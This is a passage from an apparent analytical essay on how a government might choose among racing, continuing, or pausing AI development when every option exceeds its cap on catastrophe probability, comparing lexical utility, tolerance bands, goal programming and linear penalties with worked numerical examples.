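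Roumasset also prefers the rule because people could follow it. A farmer rules out the techniques that are too risky and chooses the most profitable of the rest, or the least risky technique if all are ruled out. Maximising expected utility is harder because, when gathering information takes time or money, the farmer first has to work out how much to gather, then how much effort to put into working that out, and so on without end. A government has more analysts than a farmer, but it may also value a procedure that it can announce in advance and outsiders can check.

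Roumasset applied the rule to 67 rice farmers in the Philippine provinces of Laguna and Albay, using data from 1971–72, when high-yielding rice varieties were spreading. These varieties responded well to nitrogen fertiliser, and many economists thought that poor farmers used too little of it because they feared the risk. For each farmer, Roumasset calculated how much nitrogen per hectare would maximise expected profit and how much a farmer following lexicographic safety first would use. Each farmer's disaster level was the total of household necessities, school expenses and urgent debts, minus other income, savings, easily sold assets and available emergency loans. To estimate the chance of falling below this level, Roumasset combined yields from experimental plots with farmers' accounts of how often and how badly they had lost crops.

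Expected profit alone explained 58% of the variation in the farmers' nitrogen use, while lexicographic safety first explained 53%. Roumasset concludes that concern for safety did not explain the farmers' choices any better, though the difference is too small to show that it explained them worse.

Fertiliser made incomes more variable but usually didn't make disaster more likely. For farmers who needed more than 400 pesos per hectare to avoid disaster, fertiliser lowered the risk. For those who needed 200 to 400 pesos, the least risky amount was typically slightly above the most profitable amount. Fertiliser raised the risk only for those who needed less than 200 pesos, and for them the most profitable amount was safe enough. So when farmers had to choose between safety and profit, the safer choice was usually to use more fertiliser.

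This evidence about how farmers behave can't settle how a government ought to choose. It also doesn't clearly distinguish between the two rules, which often recommended similar amounts. But it does show that the option with the lowest probability of disaster may not be the one that looks most cautious, since a steady crop can still reliably leave a family short. Similarly, in the timing example with a background risk of 0.2% a year, launching a powerful AI system after 13.6 years carried a total risk of 3.6%, compared with 5.8% for not launching within the 30 years. A government that minimises the probability of catastrophe would therefore launch. In the running example, the pause is the safest option only because the government estimates its risk at 6%, and a high enough background risk could make even racing safer.

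### Minimising the excess or raising the cap

If no option meets a government's cap on the probability of catastrophe, the government might describe its fallback as exceeding the cap by as little as possible, or as raising the cap to the lowest level that some option meets. With a single cap, both lead to the same choice as minimising the probability of catastrophe.

Subtracting the same cap from every option's catastrophe probability leaves their order unchanged, so the pause also has the smallest excess. The order is also the same when risk is measured as a multiple of the cap, with race, status quo and pause carrying 15, 10 and 6 times the permitted risk. If the government instead raises the cap until an option meets it, the cap must rise to at least 6%, and at 6% only the pause is feasible. If several options tie for the lowest probability, expected value breaks the tie under each of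 these descriptions. With several caps, the descriptions can lead to different choices, because reducing the excess over one cap may increase the excess over another.

They can also lead to different choices over time. Suppose the government raises its cap to 6%, and someone then proposes a longer pause with a 4% catastrophe probability and a value of 85 if no catastrophe occurs. Its expected value is 0.96 × 85 = 81.6. If the cap stays at 6%, both pauses are allowed, and the government would choose the original one because its expected value is higher, at 84.6. A government still trying to get as close as possible to 1% would choose the longer pause. Anyone who raises a cap because it is unreachable should therefore keep the original cap on record and recalculate whenever the list of options changes.

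### Doing without a cap

The philosophers Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel offer their lexical utility model as a precise version of the precautionary principle. It minimises the probability of catastrophe without setting a cap on it. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne explain in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* (2023) that the model gives every outcome two utilities. One is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, and the other measures ordinary costs and benefits. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected catastrophe utility and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break a tie.

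The catastrophe score is −1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the catastrophe probability with a minus sign. That value is −0.15 for the race, −0.10 for the status quo and −0.06 for the pause, so the pause ranks first. Without a cap, the pause still ranks first even when a government would tolerate a 10% risk.

| Cap | Chance constraint | Lexicographic safety first | Lexical utility model |
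|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No answer | Pause | Pause |
| 6% | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| 10% | Status quo | Status quo | Pause |

The lexical utility model satisfies all the usual axioms of expected utility theory except continuity. Suppose someone prefers a much richer world to the present one, and the present one to extinction. Continuity implies that they are indifferent between the present world and some gamble between the richer world and extinction. They would then accept some risk of extinction, perhaps a tiny one, for a high enough chance of the richer world. In the lexical utility model, no gain makes up for any increase in that risk.

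An advantage of the lexical utility model is that, as Bartha and DesRoches argue, a decision-maker can often apply it without precise probabilities. In the running example, the government only has to know that the pause is the safest of the three options. The pause would beat the status quo on expected value if its risk were below 3%, but it loses at 6%. An official who is confident that pausing is safest, but has no idea whether its risk is nearer 2% or 6%, can therefore apply the lexical utility model but can't rank the pause and the status quo by expected value. Lexicographic safety first has the same advantage once the official knows that every option exceeds the cap.

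Steel and Bartha extend the model to several catastrophic risks in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023). If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can happen, the decision-maker minimises their expected number. If a catastrophe is "terminal", meaning that nothing that happens afterwards matters, as with human extinction, the decision-maker minimises its probability. This gives the same result as Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

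Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne generalise the model so that people can rank different kinds of catastrophe or treat them as comparable. Suppose a pause needs intrusive surveillance, which adds a separate 5% chance of permanent tyranny to the pause's 6% risk, while the status quo carries a 10% risk and no chance of tyranny. A government that considers tyranny and extinction equally catastrophic would choose the status quo, because the pause's total risk is 11%. A government that gives priority to avoiding extinction would still pause. Governments that agree on the probabilities can therefore choose differently if they define catastrophe differently.

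### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that anyone who uses the model must accept one of three unwelcome results: a trivial difference can outweigh everything else at stake, the model permits choices that run in a circle, or it leaves the decision-maker with no permissible choice.

Stefánsson's main example is a government deciding whether to lock down in a pandemic. The government counts it as a catastrophe if x patients need intensive care in a given period. Its experts all agree that without a lockdown at most x − 1 patients would need it, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open justifies that number. Then an unreliable expert predicts x patients, one more than the others' maximum. He is probably wrong, but under the model no economic gain, however large, can now justify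 staying open.

The government could avoid this by treating the line as vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. It would then keep accepting one more patient for some extra economic gain until the total was clearly catastrophic. The model would then rank the government's original policy above the one it had reached, so its choices would form a cycle. The government could break the cycle by ruling out both of two neighbouring policies when it is unclear which one it should choose. But if those were the only two available, it would have no permissible choice. This is a particular problem for Bartha and DesRoches, who claim that their model escapes the kind of paralysis Sunstein found in the precautionary principle.

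Extinction seems like an easier case, since dying out may differ in kind from nearly dying out. However, the government in the running example also counts an equally permanent collapse as a catastrophe, so it would have to decide how permanent a collapse must be to count as one.

Even with a sharp definition of catastrophe, a trivial difference in probability can determine the choice. Before physicists at CERN tested the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics including the biochemist Otto Rössler warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's review found no danger. Stefánsson thinks the test was justified but doubts that anyone could be absolutely certain it was safe. Under the lexical utility model, CERN would have to cancel the test if cancelling carried no such risk, however small the probability of catastrophe and however great the benefits. CERN could decide to ignore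 risks below some minimum probability, but one more professor's dissent might then raise its estimate just above that minimum.

This objection applies to the model even though no option for AI has zero risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson argues that the model favours whichever option has the lower probability of catastrophe, even if the difference is tiny. Lexicographic safety first faces the same objection when options fall just on either side of its cap on that probability. With a 1% cap, an option with a 1% risk and an expected value of 10 beats one with a 1.01% risk and an expected value of 90.

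Bartha, DesRoches and Steel defend the model as a practical approximation. Bartha and DesRoches point out that people often face high-stakes choices where the probabilities and values are too uncertain for standard decision theory to settle the matter, and they argue that the need to act can justify a simpler model. Steel and Bartha call lexical utilities a "sufficiently good approximation" that will probably produce better results than a continuous model that requires precise probabilities. Stefánsson accepts much of this, granting that the objections are theoretical, that the examples assume unrealistically exact predictions, and that the model may still do better than its rivals in many important decisions.

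The defence works well for the choice between the pause and the status quo. The pause is 4 points safer, and its expected value is 2.7 points lower. It might still be the safer option even if the estimates were fairly far off, and if it weren't, the government would have given up little. A rough method is much less useful when the difference in risk is smaller than the likely error and the difference in value is large.

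### When two options are almost equally risky

Suppose the 6% pause isn't available. The government can either continue as now or run a pause badly, which would hurt the economy and push much of the dangerous research abroad. The badly run pause has a 9.9% catastrophe probability and a value of 50 if no catastrophe occurs, so its expected value is about 45. Continuing as now has a 10% catastrophe probability and an expected value of 87.3.

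Both options exceed the 1% cap, so the lexicographic safety-first rule selects the badly run pause. The lexical utility model selects it too. With this choice, the government gives up about 42 points of expected value to lower the catastrophe probability by 0.1 percentage points.

A value of 0 may understate how bad a catastrophe would be. On a scale where a race that ends well is worth 100, the original 6% pause beats the status quo on expected value if the government scores catastrophe below about −68. The badly run pause wins on expected value only if that score is below about −42,000. People who think extinction is much worse than 0 on this scale can therefore consistently support the original pause and reject the badly run one.

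Nobody can estimate these risks to within 0.1 percentage points. If the analysts' error in the difference between the two options follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, there is about a 48% chance that the badly run pause is the more dangerous option. The best estimate still slightly favours the pause, but it depends on choices such as the length of the period and whether to use the mean or the median of several experts' figures. If one reasonable method gives 9.9% and another gives 10.1%, the choice of method determines which policy the rule selects.

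Under Encarnación's notion of enough safety, all options within the cap on catastrophe probability tie on safety, so expected value can decide between them. Above the cap, every difference in risk still counts, so expected value hardly ever affects the choice.

### Treating close risks as equal

One remedy is to create ties above the cap as well. The government could set a tolerance band, count options as equally safe if their catastrophe probabilities differ by no more than that amount, and choose between them by expected value. A band of 1.5 points gives sensible answers in both cases. The badly run pause ties with the status quo on safety and loses on expected value, 45 to 87.3. The original pause still beats the status quo because its catastrophe probability is 4 points lower.

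The band causes trouble when there are more options close together. Suppose the government has three variants of a pause:

| Option | Catastrophe probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 80 |
| B | 7% | 85 |
| C | 8% | 90 |

The government prefers B to A because their risks are within 1.5 points of each other and B has the higher expected value. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But it prefers A to C because C is 2 points riskier, which is outside the band, so its preferences form a cycle.

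When the options are compared two at a time, the outcome depends on the order. If A and B are compared first, B wins and then loses to C. If B and C come first, C wins and then loses to A. If A and C come first, A wins and then loses to B. An official who sets the order can therefore get any of the three. A government that kept revising its policy could also cycle through the options indefinitely, paying for each change.

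Different numbers or a narrower band wouldn't fix the problem. Stefánsson's earlier paper, *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), proves a general result that strengthens one by the philosopher Martin Peterson. Suppose a rule favours the less dangerous option whenever the difference in the probability of catastrophe is large enough, but lets better ordinary outcomes make up for some smaller increases. Such a rule can't always be transitive, so it sometimes ranks X above Y and Y above Z without ranking X above Z. The proof repeats an acceptable trade until the small increases add up to an increase too large for the rule to accept. It assumes that the probability of catastrophe can rise that far, which is hardly in doubt for AI.

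Steel objected to Peterson's version because it assumed that ordinary benefits could exactly balance an increase in the risk of catastrophe. He argued that nobody can say what an exact balance would be with only rough categories such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence". Stefánsson's proof needs only a benefit that at least makes up for the increase. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results further, to cases where people lack reliable probabilities and cases where they can't measure the competing values on a single scale. The inconsistency therefore remains even when information is poor. Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe can escape the inconsistency by refusing to accept any increase in risk in exchange for ordinary benefits, but then has to accept the badly run pause.

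#### Measuring the band from the safest option

The government can avoid cycles by comparing all the options at once. It finds the safest option, keeps every option within 1.5 percentage points of it, and chooses the one with the highest expected value from those. In the example, the safest option is A, at 6%, so the government keeps options up to 7.5%. Only A and B qualify, and the government chooses B because it has the higher expected value.

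Suppose A becomes unavailable. B is now the safest option, so the limit rises to 8.5%. This brings C within the band, where it beats B by 90 to 85. The government switches from B to C because it lost an option it wasn't going to choose.

This is partly defensible, because the safest available option shows how much safety the government could have, and it seems reasonable to judge the others by that standard. If A disappears, the government can no longer get the risk down to 6%, so an 8% risk is less of a departure from the best it can do. But the method is easy to manipulate. A lobbyist who wants C only has to get A removed from the list. Someone who wants A could add a fourth option with a 5% risk and an expected value of 10, which nobody would choose. The limit would drop to 6.5%, B would exceed it, and the government would choose A. A government using this method should therefore settle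 its list of serious options before it sees the scores, and give a reason for any later change.

Fixed brackets avoid cycles and this dependence on the list. For example, the government could treat risks from 6% up to 7.5% as one level of safety and risks from 7.5% up to 9% as the next. It would then pick B whether or not A was available. But an option with a 7.4% risk would beat one with a 7.6% risk however much lower its expected value, which is the near-tie problem again. The result also depends on where the brackets start. If one runs from 5.5% up to 7% and the next from 7% up to 8.5%, A is the only option in the safest bracket, so the government would pick A.

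#### Small increases that add up

A tolerance band can also let risk build up across separate decisions, as a cap on marginal risk can when its baseline moves with every new model.

Fixed limits have a similar weakness, which Stefánsson illustrates with farm chemicals. Each chemical's risk may be below the regulator's limit while their combined risk exceeds it, even if the chemicals don't interact. To apply the limit consistently, the regulator would have to consider together every chemical it might ever approve, which is impossible. For AI, two independent projects with a 0.6% chance of catastrophe each would pass a 1% cap separately, but their combined risk is about 1.2%. The government can reduce this problem by applying its cap and band to whole policies and keeping a running total of the risk its earlier decisions have added.

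#### How wide the band should be

A band of 1.5 points is far too wide for very small risks. It would treat a 1.2% risk and a 2.6% risk as equal, although the second is more than twice the first. The government could instead define the band as a ratio, for example by treating two risks as equal if the larger is at most 1.25 times the smaller. That handles small risks better but doesn't prevent cycles. A and B would still tie, and so would B and C, but A and C would not, because C's risk is 1.33 times A's.

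The width of the band should also reflect uncertainty about the difference in risk between options, which can be much smaller than uncertainty about the overall level of risk. One expert might put the probability of catastrophe at 60% for racing and 45% for pausing, while another puts it at 3% and 2%. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both think pausing is safer. If the government based the width on the spread between the experts' estimates, the band would be so wide that all the options tied, and the government would choose among them by expected value alone.

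In the running example, the government pauses if the band, measured from the safest option, is narrower than 4 points. If the band is 4 points or wider, the status quo ties with the pause on safety, and the government chooses it for its higher expected value.

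## Deciding which cap to break when there are several

A single cap on total risk combines dangers that can move in opposite directions. A pause lowers the risk from AI but prolongs exposure to background risk, and racing may do the opposite. A government may therefore want one cap for catastrophes that AI causes and another for all others, especially if different ministries are responsible for the two kinds.

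Suppose the government in the running example replaces its 1% cap on total risk with a 1% cap on AI-caused catastrophe and a 2% cap on other catastrophes. Its analysts split each option's total risk between the two kinds. They count only whichever catastrophe comes first, so the two risks add up to the original total.

| Option | AI-caused catastrophe | Other catastrophe | Excess over the AI cap | Excess over the other cap |
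|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 14% | 1% | 13 points | 0 |
| Status quo | 7.5% | 2.5% | 6.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Pause | 2% | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |

Together the two caps would permit a total risk of 3%, three times as much as before, but still no option meets both. With a single cap, the option with the lowest risk always exceeded it by the least. Now the government has to compare an excess over one cap with an excess over the other.

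### Finding the caps that conflict

Before relaxing any cap, the government should find out which caps together rule out every path. Engineers with an unsolvable problem look for an irreducible infeasible subsystem, which *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) defines as a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, but can be if any one of them is removed.

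*Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007) describes a simple way to find one, the deletion filter. It drops each constraint in turn and checks whether any option meets the rest. If one does, the filter puts the constraint back, and otherwise it discards the constraint for good. When the government drops its AI cap, racing meets the other cap, so the AI cap goes back. When it drops the other cap, no option meets the AI cap, so the other cap is discarded. Only the AI cap remains. The two caps aren't yet in conflict, because no option meets the AI cap whatever the government does about wars and pandemics.

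Chinneck recommends repairing the problem and then testing again. Suppose the government raises the AI cap to 2%, the lowest level that any option meets. Pausing now meets the AI cap and racing meets the other, but no option meets both, so the filter returns both caps. The government could then raise the other cap to 4% and pause, or raise the AI cap to 14% and race. It could also raise the AI cap to 7.5% and the other to 2.5%, and continue as now.

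A longer list can contain several conflicts. If the government also capped total risk at 5%, no option would meet that cap either, so the cap would be a second irreducible set by itself. The deletion filter returns only one set. If it tests the total cap first, it returns the other two caps, and if it tests the total cap last, it returns the total cap. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes software that includes a tool of this kind, warns that a problem may have many such sets and that these tools generally don't guarantee finding the smallest. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) explains that making the problem solvable by removing constraints requires removing at least one from every set. Here the government would have to give up the total cap and one of the other two.

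### Measuring how badly an option breaks the caps

One of Chinneck's definitions of the best repair is the one that changes the fewest constraints. With the original caps of 1% and 2%, this definition favors racing, which breaks only the AI cap, while the other two options break both. But racing carries 14 times the permitted AI risk, which a count of broken caps doesn't reflect.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, avoid counts of this kind in their rules for self-driving cars. If a speed rule scored only whether a car broke the limit, a car that had to break it would score the same whether it went slightly too fast for a second or far too fast for a minute. They prefer to measure how long the car exceeds the limit, and perhaps by how much. Their method never classes a situation as infeasible, because a car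 still has to do something even when all its possible outcomes are terrible.

Goal programming applies the same idea to many kinds of planning. *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations* (Charnes and Cooper, 1975) dates the method to about 1952 and its name to about ten years later. A planner sets a numerical goal for each objective and looks for the option closest to these goals. A cap is a goal with only an upper limit, so an option loses credit for exceeding it but gains none for staying well below it.

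"Closest" can mean several things. Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Application of Goal Programming to Tackle Multiobjective Problems*, describe the three most common versions, which use a strict order of priority, a weighted sum of the deviations, or the largest deviation. In the running example, the lowest score wins in each row:

| Rule | Race | Status quo | Pause | Choice |
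|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over the AI cap first | 13 | 6.5 | 1 | Pause |
| Excess over the other cap first | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | Race |
| Sum of excesses, equal weights | 13 | 7 | 3 | Pause |
| Sum of excesses, weight of 10 on the other cap | 13 | 11.5 | 21 | Status quo |
| Largest ratio of risk to cap | 14 | 7.5 | 2 | Pause |

### A strict order of priority

With strict priority, the government minimises its excess over the more important cap and considers the other cap only to break ties. It pauses if the AI cap has priority and races if the other cap does, because racing is the only option that meets that other cap. It never chooses the status quo, which has the second-smallest excess over both caps.

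Controllers in oil refineries and chemical plants use priorities like these. In model predictive control, a computer repeatedly forecasts how the plant will behave and chooses the settings with the best forecast that stays within limits. A disturbance can make it impossible to stay within all the limits. *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling* (Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues, 2001) reports that several industrial controllers then drop the lowest-priority limits. The paper's own method keeps all the limits but allows violations, which it minimises in order of priority.

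The difference would matter to a government that puts the other cap first. Suppose it could also race more slowly, with a 9% AI risk, a 1.8% risk of other catastrophes and an expected value of 84. Both kinds of race meet the 2% cap. If the government dropped its AI cap, it would choose the faster race for its expected value of 85. If it kept the AI cap and minimised the excess over it, it would choose the slower race, with 5 points less AI risk. Vada and colleagues' approach is clearly better here, because the government can still use a cap it can't meet to choose between its options.

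Strict priority has the same trouble with near-ties as the single-cap lexicographic rule, though. Vada and colleagues give an example with three violations listed in order of importance. A plan with violations of 0.10, 0.01 and 10,000 beats one with 0.10, 0.011 and 0 because its second violation is 0.001 smaller.

They tested their method on a simulated distillation column that separates gasoline from diesel, with nine levels of priority. A disturbance caused violations at three of the levels, but the column was back within all its limits a minute later. A refinery can tolerate a minute outside its limits, but when the government exceeds a cap, it accepts a higher probability of a catastrophe that can't be reversed.

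#### A learning method that stops counting a constraint once it is met

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply strict priority to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the lowest costs. They train one neural network for the main objective and another for each constraint. Each action then gets a score for each constraint:

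> score = max(K, Q)

Q is the action's expected future cost on that constraint, and K is the highest cost the designer tolerates. As with Encarnación's safety score, the constraint stops counting once an action meets it.

The program keeps the actions that meet the most important constraint, then those that also meet the next, and so on. If some actions meet every constraint, it picks the one that does best on the main objective. If none of the remaining actions meets the next constraint, it picks the one that violates that constraint least and ignores the constraints below it. With the AI cap first, this procedure would choose the pause regardless of the other cap.

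Giuseppi and Pietrabissa tested the method on a simulated cart that moves from side to side to keep a pole upright. The main objective was to use little force, subject to two constraints. The more important one limited how often the pole could lean more than 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees), and the other limited how often the cart could stray more than 0.1 metres from the centre. When each violation was allowed up to 5% of the time, the pole and the cart were each outside their range less than 1% of the time, with an average force of 1.39 newtons. A program that used a single weighted score also met both limits but used an average of 2.54 newtons. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa acknowledge that better weights might have narrowed this gap, but finding the weights had already taken an extensive search. Unlike the weighted program, their method could also switch to limits of 15% without retraining.

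The results are good evidence that the method can save effort when the constraints are compatible. They are little evidence about what to do when constraints conflict, because the program could meet both constraints in these tests. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa note that if no solution meets every constraint, the result generally depends on the order of the constraints. The designer still has to choose that order.

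### Adding up the excesses

A weighted sum lets a large improvement on one cap make up for a small loss on the other. If w is the weight on the other cap, an option's score is:

> excess over the AI cap + w × excess over the other cap

Race scores 13, the status quo scores 6.5 + 0.5w, and pause scores 1 + 2w. Pause has the lowest score if w is below about 3.7, the status quo if w is between 3.7 and 13, and race if w is above 13. A government that cares three times as much about exceeding the other cap would therefore still choose pause, as would one that gives the AI cap absolute priority.

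A finite weight can also reproduce strict priority for the other cap. It has to exceed 13 here because racing, compared with the status quo, cuts the excess over that cap by half a point but raises the excess over the AI cap by 6.5 points. Vada and colleagues wrote an algorithm to compute such weights for their distillation column. In the version with nine priority levels, the most important limit got a weight of 1, the next got 113.9 and the third got 62.9. The weights don't rank the limits by importance, because each depends on how much breaking one limit would relieve another. An official who gave the most important cap the biggest weight could therefore get the wrong result.

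Adding up excesses can also favour the more dangerous option. Suppose the government finds a policy with a 5% AI risk and no risk of other catastrophes. Its total risk is 5%, compared with 6% for the pause. But its excess is 4 points and the pause's is 3, so an equally weighted sum favours the pause. The sum doesn't count how far the new policy falls below the other cap.

#### Squaring the excesses

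*Optimization with Least Constraint Violation* (Dai and Zhang, 2020) studies a similar fallback for problems with several constraints. A planner finds the options with the smallest total violation, then picks the one that does best on the original objective.

In their example, two numbers must add up to at most 1 and also to at least 2, which is impossible, and the objective is to minimise the sum of the numbers' squares. They measure the violation by squaring the amount by which each constraint fails and adding the results. This makes one large failure worse than two failures half its size, so the best compromise is a sum of 1.5, and the best pair with that sum is 0.75 and 0.75. Without squaring the failures, every sum from 1 to 2 would be an equally good compromise, because the two failures would always total 1. Minimising the sum of the numbers' squares would then give 0.5 and 0.5, which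 add up to 1 and break only the second constraint.

Squaring the excesses would also change the government's choice. With a weight of 10 on the other cap, the government would choose the status quo if it left the excesses unsquared. If it squared them, race would score 169, the status quo 44.75 and pause 41, so it would pause. The government therefore needs to justify both the weight and the way it measures the excess.

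### The largest ratio of risk to cap

The government could instead divide each risk by its cap and judge each option by its larger ratio. Pause carries twice the permitted risk under both caps, so it scores 2. The status quo scores 7.5 and race scores 14, both because of the AI cap. This method favors a balanced option and doesn't require explicit weights.

The caps then act as weights themselves. Caps of 1% and 2% make one point of AI risk count as much as two points of other risk. Pinheiro and colleagues warn that if one target is much harder to reach than the rest, the search will concentrate on that target alone. In the running example, tightening the cap on other catastrophes changes the choice twice, although no option becomes any safer or more dangerous:

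| Cap on other catastrophes | Race | Status quo | Pause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 7.5 | 2 | Pause |
| 0.5% | 14 | 7.5 | 8 | Status quo |
| 0.1% | 14 | 25 | 40 | Race |

Announcing an even stricter limit had no effect when there was only one unreachable cap, but when there are two, an official who wants to race could secure that outcome by demanding near-perfect protection from pandemics.

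An extremely strict AI cap has the opposite effect. If the government used Russell's figure as its AI cap and kept the 2% cap on other catastrophes, the pause's AI risk would be nearly 67,000 times the cap. An option with a 1.9% AI risk and a 50% risk of other catastrophes would then rank above the pause.

### Who could justify the order or the weights

Each of the three options wins under some rule, even with the same risk estimates and the same two caps. The policy depends on the order or the weights, so whoever sets them needs to justify them.

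Vada and colleagues could base their priorities for the distillation column on what the products were worth. They assumed that gasoline was more valuable than diesel and that a high production rate mattered more than saving energy. Charnes and Cooper describe a less clear-cut case, in which the US Coast Guard had to decide what share of oil transfers to monitor. The penalties for missing its goal reflected both people's confidence in the link between monitoring and spills and the programme managers' subjective judgments and preferences. Penalties set this way may be acceptable for a monitoring programme, but they are a weak basis for a choice that affects everyone's survival.

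The government in the example has a strong argument for equal weights, because it defines catastrophe in the same way under both caps, so a percentage point of probability is equally bad under either. But this is really an argument for minimising total risk, which would also avoid the mistake of rejecting the 5% policy. A government that wants separate caps needs a reason other than how bad the outcomes are.

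Responsibility is one possible reason to put one cap first. An AI regulator could prioritize the AI cap because its legal mandate covers only AI, though the government as a whole couldn't give that reason. Censi and colleagues give an example in which a car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their rules rank collisions that are the car's fault as worse, so the car hits the object. A government might similarly give more weight to catastrophes from AI systems it has licensed than to a pandemic it failed to prevent. However, if its AI pause prolongs the danger from pandemics, it shares responsibility for that danger.

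Censi and colleagues think that nationwide regulations, based on public debate, should ideally set the priorities for self-driving cars. The case for this is stronger when the choice affects a whole population, although a vote can't correct a bad risk estimate. Censi and colleagues also let designers leave some rules unranked. If the government did this with its two caps, one option would beat another only if it exceeded one cap by less and the other by no more. None of the three options would beat another. But a badly run pause with a 2.5% AI risk and a 7.4% risk of other catastrophes would lose to the original pause on both caps, so ministers could reject it without agreeing on how to rank the caps.

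People may find it easier to choose between actual options than to set weights in the abstract. Pinheiro and colleagues have the decision-maker pick a preferred solution from a set of realistic trade-offs, and in one version of their method they then work out which weights best explain that choice. Ministers could check their own preferences in the same way. Anyone who prefers the status quo to the pause under a weighted sum must put a weight of at least 3.7 on the other cap, which means treating a point of risk from wars and pandemics as at least 3.7 times as important as a point of risk from AI. They would have to justify that difference, because the government counts both outcomes as equally bad.

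## Charging a penalty for the excess over the cap

The rules for several caps compare one excess with another and leave expected value to break ties. A government can instead put a price on the excess and subtract it from an option's expected value. With the single 1% cap of the running example, an option's score is then:

> score = expected value − λ × excess

The price, λ, is the number of value points that the government deducts for each percentage point above the cap.

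| Option | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 85 | 78 | 71 | 57 |
| Status quo | 87.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 | 69.3 |
| Pause | 84.6 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| Choice | Status quo | Status quo | Pause | Pause |

The pause has an expected value 2.7 points lower than the status quo and an excess 4 percentage points smaller. It therefore scores higher than the status quo when λ exceeds 2.7 ÷ 4, or 0.675. Race scores lower than the status quo at every penalty rate, since it has both a lower expected value and a larger excess.

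A penalty handles near-ties much better than a lexicographic rule does. For example, the badly run pause beats the status quo only if λ is above about 420. A penalty also avoids the cycles that a tolerance band can cause, because each option has a single score that doesn't depend on the other options.

### Penalties when some option meets the cap

Mathematicians often use penalties to solve problems with hard limits. In *Solving Chance Constrained Programs via a Penalty based Difference of Convex Approach*, Li, Jiang and Jiang (2026) replace a chance constraint with a penalty for violating it, so that a computer can begin its search with a plan that breaks the constraint. The penalty is zero for any plan that meets the constraint. Under certain conditions on the objective and the constraint, if the penalty per unit of violation is large enough, the best plan under the hard constraint is also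 the best plan under the penalty.

With a 6% cap, for instance, the government's original rule selects the pause, and so does the penalty if λ is above 0.675. At λ = 0.5, the status quo beats the pause by 85.3 to 84.6 even though it is 4 percentage points over the cap, so the penalty doesn't enforce the cap if λ is too low.

This equivalence requires that some plan meet the constraint. With a 1% cap, none does, so the hard rule selects no plan for the penalty to match. A very high penalty then selects the least risky option, as lexicographic safety first does, while a lower penalty lets expected value affect the choice.

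### Why an unreachable cap drops out

If every option exceeds the cap, the cap's level makes no difference to how a linear penalty ranks the options. Let p be an option's catastrophe probability in per cent. Its excess is p − α, so:

> score = expected value − λ(p − α) = expected value − λp + λα

The last term, λα, is the same for every option. At λ = 1, raising the cap from 1% to 5% raises all three scores by 4 points, and the pause still leads the status quo by 1.3.

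The remaining terms are an expected value with a different number for catastrophe. Write P for the same probability as a fraction, so that p = 100P, and V for the option's value if no catastrophe occurs. Since catastrophe was worth 0, the original expected value was (1 − P)V. Subtracting λp gives:

> (1 − P) × V + P × (−100λ)

A linear penalty therefore ranks the options as expected value would if a catastrophe were worth −100λ instead of 0. At λ = 0.675, a catastrophe is worth −67.5, and both the pause and the status quo come to 80.55.

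When every path exceeds the cap, adding the penalty amounts to using expected value with a lower score for catastrophe. A government that adopts the penalty as a compromise between its cap and expected value therefore has to defend that lower score. Choosing λ = 1, for example, puts catastrophe as far below zero as a successful race is above it. If the government had already thought carefully about the loss and settled on 0, the penalty would count part of the loss twice. If it chose 0 for convenience, or left out future generations, a lower score may be right, but it could lower the score openly and drop the cap from the calculation.

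The cap matters again once some option falls below it. With an 8% cap, the pause has no excess and the status quo has 2 points, so the pause wins only if λ is above 1.35. That threshold is twice as high as when both options exceed the cap, because the penalty doesn't count the 2 points by which the pause falls below the cap. With a 10% cap, neither option is penalized, and the status quo wins at any λ.

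### Arzac's investor

*Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) starts with the hard cap and reaches the same kind of formula. Arzac's investor wants the highest expected wealth but caps the probability of ruin, defined as final wealth below some survival level s. Like the lexical utility model, a fixed cap violates the continuity axiom, because no gain in expected wealth can make up for exceeding it. It also violates the independence axiom, which says that someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a lottery with X as one of its prizes to the same lottery with Y in X's place.

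Arzac points out that supporters of caps admit that the right cap may depend on how much expected wealth it costs. He therefore asks how investors should choose if they care only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and accept the axioms of expected utility. A theorem of Harry Markowitz's gives the answer. Such investors must rank portfolios by:

> E(W) + cF(s)

Here E(W) is expected wealth, F(s) is the probability of ruin, and c is a constant, which Arzac takes to be negative so that more wealth is always better. Any other formula that fits the axioms is just a rescaling of this one.

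This is because a lottery over portfolios averages both their expected wealth and their ruin probability. If an investor is indifferent between two portfolios, independence makes a coin toss between them equally good. The toss has an expected wealth and a ruin probability halfway between theirs. On a graph of the two quantities, combinations that the investor likes equally therefore lie on a straight line, and independence also makes these lines parallel. Their common slope gives the fixed amount of extra expected wealth that the investor requires for each unit of added ruin probability. The government's linear penalty has the same form, with c equal to −100λ.

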